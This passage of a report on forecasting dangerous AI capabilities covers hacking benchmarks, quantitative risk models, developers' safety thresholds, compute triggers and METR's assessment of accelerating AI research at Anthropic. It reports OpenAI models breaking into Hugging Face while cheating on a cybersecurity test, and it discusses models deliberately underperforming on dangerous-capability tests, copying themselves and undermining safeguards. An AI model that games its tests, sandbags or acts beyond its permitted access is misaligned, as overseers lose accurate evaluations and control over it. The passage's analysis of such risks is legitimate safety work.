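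The polls have the opposite weakness, because they can easily miss a real increase. If 1,000 people answered each poll, a rise from 10% to 12% could be due to chance. People may also not know that someone has stolen their data, and a ransomware attack on a factory may never affect a typical adult directly.

International Business Times' *AI Is Getting Consistently Better At Hacking. Data Breach Notices Are Climbing* (2026) covers an Identity Theft Resource Center report that counted more data breaches in the first half of 2026 than in the previous period. This count and the polls could both be right, although they appear to conflict, because they cover mostly different periods. The polls compare June with September, while nearly all of the half-year came before Claude Fable 5 launched on 9 June.

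### Why capability and harm come apart

The surge in disclosed flaws is also compatible with the flat poll results, because most of the disclosures come from defenders, who can fix flaws in their own software before anyone attacks. Wiblin reports, for instance, that Firefox's security fixes rose from 25 in January to 423 in April. AI skill contributed to this rise and may have prevented some attacks, though higher spending on the search probably explains part of the rise too. A published fix can also help attackers by showing them what to exploit on machines that haven't been updated. The net effect depends on how quickly users install updates, which neither an index nor a hacking test measures.

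Reporting delays make it hard to tell when flaws were found. Epoch AI's *Data on cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that by 22 May, Anthropic said Mythos Preview had identified more than ten thousand severe flaws, but not all of these were public. Some of the flaws disclosed in July may therefore have been found in the spring. Severity ratings also change after publication. Epoch AI first reported that June's count was more than 3.5 times the earlier record, but later revised that record from about 440 to 490, which lowered the ratio to just over 3.

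Attackers don't necessarily use the best models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. None used Fable or Mythos-class models, except in one case of illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). This evidence is limited because Fable was available for less than three of those months and the report covers only notable cases that Anthropic detected. Still, it suggests that a forecast of the best model's ability may be a poor guide to the tools criminals are using at the time.

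Criminals can also break into systems without exploiting software flaws. Clyde & Co's *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026) cites Verizon's annual breach report, in which attackers started 31% of breaches by exploiting software flaws and 13% with stolen credentials. If AI doubled the number of breaches that start with a software flaw and changed nothing else, total breaches would rise by 31%. A model twice as good at writing exploits would raise the total by even less if attackers already had enough exploits but lacked time, or people to collect ransoms.

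Wiblin lists several possible reasons why no disaster was visible in the weeks after Mythos Preview: safeguards worked, breaches went unnoticed, criminals were slow to act, or the model was so far ahead that attackers had nothing comparable. If criminals are slow or lack access, the harm may only be delayed, and the capability forecast would still have been a useful warning. If defenders are fixing flaws faster than attackers can use them, much of the harm may never happen.

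In a serious incident in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face with no human attacker involved. They were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test and used at least three previously unknown flaws. Epoch AI points out that cyber benchmarks had already suggested that leading models could carry out this kind of attack. Directly forecasting hacking ability could have anticipated the models' skill, but predicting the incident would also have required forecasting how they would behave and how well OpenAI would contain them.

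### Turning scores into expected losses

Quantitative risk models are designed to include these missing steps. In their pilot, Murray and colleagues asked experts how AI would change one step of one attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, extends the approach to nine types of cyber risk. Each model divides an attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. The modellers start from the harm expected without AI, then estimate how an AI with a given score on Cybench or BountyBench, another hacking benchmark, would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage they do.

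Some of these estimates come from human experts in a Delphi study, where panel members usually answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and can then revise their own. Others come from language models simulating experts. Using models makes it practical to cover many more steps, but the simulated experts probably learned from similar texts, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among independent specialists.

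Only a small part of such a model comes from measurement.

| Input | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|
| The AI model's benchmark score | Measurement |
| Attacks and losses without AI | Incident records where they exist, otherwise judgment |
| Effect of the score on each attack step | Judgment of human or simulated experts |
| Effect of the score on the number of attackers and attempts | Judgment of human or simulated experts |
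| Defenders' response | Assumption |

The experts' judgments matter a great deal because the model multiplies them. Suppose experts think that AI raises the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the chance of success by a factor of about 1.4 each, with a 90% interval of 1 to 2 for each factor. The central estimate is then a 2.8-fold rise in losses. If the three errors are independent, the 90% interval for that rise is about 1.6 to 5.2. If the experts underestimate or overestimate all three factors together, the interval is 1 to 8. An error of a few points in the benchmark score would have little effect by comparison.

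The measured input, Cybench, is also saturated. A risk model that relies on it would assign Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview nearly the same risk, even though Opus 4.6 produced 2 Firefox exploits and Mythos Preview produced 181. The modellers could switch to an index that doesn't saturate, such as the Cyber ECI, but experts would then have to judge what a score of 165 implies for a criminal's chance of installing malware. With Cybench, experts can at least compare the tasks with a real attack. They could do the same with simulated networks, which are therefore a more promising input as long as models still fail on some of them.

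*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) takes a step in this direction. Its cyber model uses public incident data and results from simulated networks as well as benchmark scores. It also accounts for how a developer releases an AI model, since the same hacking ability is more dangerous in a model that anyone can download than in one restricted to selected companies.

The same analysis attempted a biological version but found too little evidence to support a numerical threshold. Unlike hacking, biology has no frequent incidents to calibrate a model against. Experts in the 2025 biorisk survey gave probabilities for an epidemic, but those are further judgments, not data that could be used to check a model. The largest public laboratory trial provides some measurements, but a modeller who used its main result would be estimating AI's effect from nine successful participants.

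## Which forecasts can guide decisions about safeguards?

Developers have to decide when to build safeguards even where nobody can estimate the expected harm, as in biology. A forecast helps with that decision if it predicts an event that the developer has agreed to act on, early enough for the developer to finish the safeguards. It also has to indicate what to build, because a filter that blocks questions about pathogens has little in common with security that can keep a foreign intelligence service from stealing a model.

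### What companies have agreed to act on

The leading developers publish frameworks that list their capability thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has four: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that could sabotage the company's work, and one for automated research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's September 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* covers similar capabilities.

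| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Significant help for people with basic technical training | Meaningful help for novices in making known threats | Enough help for modestly resourced groups to add severe expected harm |
| Hacking | No threshold in the table | Automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of flaws | Enough help with major attacks to add severe expected harm |
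| AI research | Twice the normal rate of AI progress, or a substitute for all research staff | A superhuman research agent, or a model generation's progress in a fifth of the 2024 time | AI progress substantially faster than in the past |

The biology and hacking thresholds describe what someone could do with a model, so a direct forecast suits them. All three companies define the AI research threshold at least partly by the pace of general progress, which is what an index measures, but the paces they chose differ a lot. Progress at three times the 2024 pace would be well past Anthropic's threshold and well short of OpenAI's.

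Anthropic has no separate threshold for hacking, although its Mythos Preview model was the first to take over The Last Ones. A forecast of hacking ability could still influence the company's decisions, but it wouldn't correspond to any promise in that table.

The wording is also vague. Forecasting "significant help" requires choosing a test and a score to represent it, and two reasonable choices could give dates a year or more apart. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI gives no criterion for a superhuman research scientist and never defines the safeguards it would need at that level.

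Companies often act before they know that a model has crossed a threshold. Some time after GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out hacking capabilities at the critical level, its highest, based on test results and expert assessments. Anthropic had a similar problem with AI research in February 2026, when ruling out its threshold was getting harder and required judgments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). So a developer may need to forecast when its tests will no longer rule out a dangerous capability, which can be much earlier than when a model becomes dangerous.

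Anthropic has also changed what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Its current policy separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following those recommendations alone. It still promises to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Applying that condition requires forecasting other companies' models. A general capability index is convenient for this because most developers publish benchmark scores, while few publish detailed hacking or biology results.

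### What the EU asks developers to forecast

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) makes forecasting part of a developer's safety framework. The Code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For each serious risk, signatories must define measurable tiers based on model capabilities. They then estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached.

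These estimates can be date ranges or probability distributions. Developers can draw on surveys and on forecasts made jointly with other companies, but they have to explain their assumptions and uncertainties. The Code doesn't prescribe a method, so a company could extrapolate a general capability index and convert the result, extrapolate its models' hacking scores, or ask experts.

The Code also calls for a description of the safeguards that each tier would require. One document therefore contains the trigger, the date and the response, which is most of what people need to decide on safeguards. But the Code doesn't require developers to score their past forecasts, and they only have to publish summaries of their frameworks when this is necessary to deal with the risk. Outsiders may therefore never learn whether a company's forecasts were accurate.

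### Training compute as a general trigger

Lawmakers have mostly relied on a simpler trigger, the amount of computing used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) calculations. California's law on frontier AI applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations.

A trigger based on training compute gives lead time without any forecast of capability, because a developer knows roughly how large a training run will be before it starts. The measure can't saturate, and a regulator can check it against records of chips and electricity. But it doesn't show which danger to prepare for, and the same amount of compute produces more capability every year. Anthropic's policy describes an illustrative normal year in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple. At that rate of efficiency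 gain, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations three years later using a 27th of the compute, far below the legal threshold. Training compute also excludes the compute used to run a model, which made such a difference to the hacking results.

Anthropic's early policy set a safety margin in compute. The company was supposed to design its tests to give warning while models would still need six times as much effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) to become dangerous. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it hadn't designed its tests in one field to do this, and that it couldn't confidently predict the margin with its techniques. It relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

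Even if a sixfold margin is correct, it runs out sooner when progress speeds up. In Anthropic's illustration, effective compute grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9 in a normal year, so a sixfold margin lasts about ten months. If progress is twice as fast, effective compute grows by a factor of 81 in a year, and the margin lasts about five months. Safeguards that take six months would be ready in time at the normal rate but late at the faster one.

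### Using an index to detect faster AI research

Anthropic's tracking of automated AI research is the main case of a company using an index to watch for a particular danger. Anthropic worries about this danger because, according to its policy, the other threats could all develop very quickly if AI speeds up AI research.

Anthropic considers the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It also considers it crossed if there is "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions:

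- General capabilities are improving, or the company expects them to improve, at twice the rate it would otherwise expect and twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI.
- Automation is a plausible and substantial cause, so that the trend would probably lead to even faster progress.

"Twice the rate" means two years of normal progress in one year. An earlier version of the policy could also be read as doubling researchers' productivity, but Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it meant progress in capabilities. An index is a natural way to measure that progress.

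The other evidence was not very convincing. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on this risk and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. A staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

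Anthropic's version of the ECI, the AECI, combines external benchmarks with internal ones, so its values aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's. The AECI can include models the company uses but hasn't released. Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it tracks METR's time horizons fairly well, perhaps because it relies heavily on programming tasks that models carry out as agents. That reliance would make it more relevant to AI research than to laboratory biology.

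To find a speed-up, an analyst has to decide where the trend changes. In April 2026, Anthropic calculated the slope of its index with Mythos Preview included. If the trend changed at Claude Opus 4.5, growth had risen from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it changed one model later, at Opus 4.6, growth had risen from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. Mythos Preview was almost 6 points above the old trend line, but the next public model, Opus 4.7, was only about 1 point above it, so at that stage Mythos Preview could have been an outlier.

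In its August report, Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic expressed less certainty in a private version of the report. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was a speedup just below a factor of 2, and that it thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low but still considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

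### METR's assessment

METR then spent eleven weeks investigating from inside the company, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use, but didn't test the unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. The figures compare growth since October 2025 with growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

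| Basis of the estimate | Growth relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, with other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment, including unpublished evidence | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumed distribution of task difficulty. Brinsa reports that METR thought most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the range of 1.1 to 2.9 is a better guide to how much we can learn from the index.

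METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the rise since then and weaken the case for a doubling. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone are compatible with one jump at Mythos and no lasting change of pace. When unreleased internal models were added, the estimate rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 and that explanation no longer worked. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's data and found that a mixed explanation, with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fits quite well.

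METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it, so a forecaster who watched only compute would have missed it. But factors other than AI, such as hiring, probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast when reasoning training arrived in 2024, while Anthropic's did not. Anthropic's speed-up a year later was about the same size, so a rival explanation is that it might be the same technique taking effect late. If so, it is a one-time gain, and the index would look the same as it does now.

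METR had other evidence for its view, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the details could help other developers speed up, which may well be true. But outsiders can rely only on the judgment of people who saw more and on an index that can't distinguish between the main explanations.

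### Had Anthropic crossed its threshold?

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low. But METR considers it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These two judgments are consistent because an early-warning threshold is designed so that models cross it while the risk is still low.

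In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) goes further and concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation and didn't see the redacted evidence. Anthropic wrote in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

The index alone isn't enough to settle this. If we take the 95% interval at face value, there is a roughly even chance that growth had more than doubled. The second condition doesn't help much, because it requires only that automation is a plausible and substantial cause. If AI caused 80% of a rise in the rate from 1 to 1.9, it alone would have brought the rate to about 1.7, but the policy doesn't explicitly require AI to account for the whole doubling.

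Cotra also works backwards from the index to the ability it is meant to indicate. Capabilities depend on both training compute and methods, so doubling their growth without extra compute requires methods to improve about two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers' work has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times, and perhaps ten times by now because easier ideas are found first. In an informal poll, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about twelve times. The agreement isn't strong evidence, because the calculation would have fit a wide range of answers and METR treated the poll as very loose. But the calculation shows why a modest change in an index could reflect a very large change in a specific capability.

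If Anthropic declares the threshold crossed, it plans to respond broadly. It would keep and analyse logs of all important AI development work, check its models systematically for hidden goals, improve its attempts to break its own safeguards, and pursue ambitious security projects. It would also have to get a full outside review of any heavily redacted risk report. These measures make sense when many dangers might arrive sooner. None is as specific as the filters and access controls that the policy requires for biological weapons.

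### Deciding whether to start now

The earlier example of a hacking threshold shows how such numbers could affect a decision. The derived forecast was 15 months (standard error 6 months), the direct forecast was 8 months (standard error 8 months), and the combined forecast was 12.5 months (standard error 4.8 months).

Suppose the safeguards take six months to build. Starting now instead of waiting costs an extra $5 million, and having no safeguards when a model crosses the threshold would cost $50 million. Starting now is worthwhile if the chance of crossing within six months is more than 10%, since 10% of $50 million is $5 million. If forecast errors follow a bell curve, the forecasts imply the following chances.

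| Forecast | Crossing within 6 months | Start now? | Crossing within 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derived | 7% | No | 16% |
| Direct | 40% | Yes | 55% |
| Combined | 9% | No | 23% |

All three central dates are more than six months away, so a developer who looked only at those dates would wait. The direct forecast supports starting partly because its date is earlier and partly because it is so uncertain. It includes a 16% chance that the capability has already arrived, which is impossible. Removing that chance lowers the direct figure from 40% to 29%, still well above 10%.

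The combined forecast is only just below the cutoff, and it assumes that the two forecasts' errors are independent. If their correlation were 0.5, the chance would be almost exactly 10%. The derived forecast is also sensitive to its standard error. If that were 8 months instead of 6, the chance of crossing within six months would be 13%, and the developer should start. A forecast with an accurate central date but too small a standard error can therefore lead to a worse decision than one with a less accurate date and a realistic standard error.

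The choice between the two methods may not matter when the danger is severe or the safeguards are slow to put in place. If the safeguards take nine months, the forecasts agree because all three chances are above the 10% cutoff. They also agree if being unprotected would cost $100 million, which lowers the cutoff to 5%. At $20 million the cutoff is 25%, and only the direct forecast favours starting.

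METR's findings would matter a great deal if the forecaster had based the derived forecast on the old rate of progress and a general speed-up applied equally to hacking.

| Progress relative to the old rate | Derived forecast | Crossing within 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 15 months | 7% |
| 1.4 | 10.7 months | 14% |
| 1.9 | 7.9 months | 27% |

Even the lowest of METR's three main figures, 1.4, would justify starting, so the developer can act on the index without knowing whether progress has doubled. But speeding up the direct forecast in the same way would be a mistake if recent hacking results already reflect the faster pace.

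### Dangers that nobody listed

A direct forecast covers only the dangers that someone thought to test for. OpenAI is still developing tests and threat descriptions for some capabilities, including the ability of models to copy themselves, undermine safeguards, or deliberately underperform. Forecasters have little direct evidence to extrapolate from for these capabilities, but most of them probably require planning, programming and persistence, which a general index measures.

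Supporters of the index can therefore argue that it is the only warning of an unexpected danger. METR's criticism of the February report gives this argument some support. Someone who tested only whether AI could fully replace researchers would have found that it couldn't, and could have missed a large speed-up in research with the researchers still in place.

The index rises with nearly every major release, so an alarm based on its level would go off all the time. Anthropic avoids this by watching for a change in the rate of increase, but the simulations described earlier showed that this method also produces many false alarms. Those are tolerable if responding to them takes little effort. A developer could respond to an unexpected jump by repeating its specific tests early, and add burdensome safeguards only if one of those tests finds a problem.

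Anthropic already has rules of this general kind. It publishes a new analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has analysed before. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it also promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every future model clearly more capable than that one, to avoid relying only on its subjective judgment about the research threshold.

A general capability index can also miss dangers because it is built from benchmarks. It gives warning of a danger nobody has listed only if that danger rises along with the abilities those benchmarks measure. A model could get better at manipulating people or guiding someone through laboratory work without much change in a score based on mathematics and programming. An index also doesn't show whether a team should work on filtering biology answers or on monitoring hacking attempts. Some measures, such as protecting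 a model from theft, help against most dangers, and a general warning may be specific enough for those. For most safeguards against misuse, developers need direct tests to choose the safeguards and check that they work.

### How can developers game each kind of trigger?

Developers benefit from high scores on public benchmarks, which attract customers and investors, but a high score on a test of dangerous capabilities can bring delays and expensive safeguards. A public index is therefore more likely to be too high than too low, and a developer that tried to hold its score down would make its product look worse.

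This protection is weaker when the trigger is a change of pace. A company that tunes an older model to benchmarks raises the baseline, which makes later growth look slower. It can also choose which internal benchmarks to include, which models to count, and where the normal period ends. METR's findings don't show that Anthropic did any of this deliberately, but the difference between 1.1 and 2.9 shows how much these choices can change the result. The best defence is to settle the calculation before the results come in and let someone else run it.

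On a direct test, a developer can get a low score by using a small token budget or a poor setup, or by counting refusals as failures. It could also train a model to do badly on the known tasks without removing the ability. Models might also underperform on purpose, a possibility OpenAI studies. Outside evaluators with secret tasks and generous token budgets make all of this harder, but they are not equally available for every danger. According to the critique of OpenAI's self-improvement threshold, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 listed outside evaluators for biology and hacking but none for self-improvement.

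Developers would find it difficult to get around a compute threshold by misreporting. They can more easily stay below it by training a smaller model on a larger model's answers, or by using more computing power when the model runs rather than during training.

A company can also change the threshold instead of the score. Anthropic revised its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons in May 2026, and its *Risk Report* (2026) also lists a changed threshold for automated research. Such changes can be improvements, and a definition that covers partial automation addresses one of METR's criticisms. But if a company changes a definition after its models come close to meeting it, forecasts made for the old version no longer correspond to any promise. Forecasters could keep scoring the original wording alongside the new one.

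Outside review has weaknesses too. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions and received no compensation from Anthropic except free use of Anthropic's models, but Anthropic decided what the public could see. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work.

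Using both kinds of measurement makes some forms of gaming easier to notice. If a developer hides a model's hacking skill but keeps its general score high for customers, the model's hacking score will be unusually far below what its general score predicts (a negative domain residual). This gap can also have innocent causes, such as removing dangerous material from the training data, so it isn't proof of gaming. But evaluators can use it to decide which models to test again, with a larger budget and tasks the developer hasn't seen.
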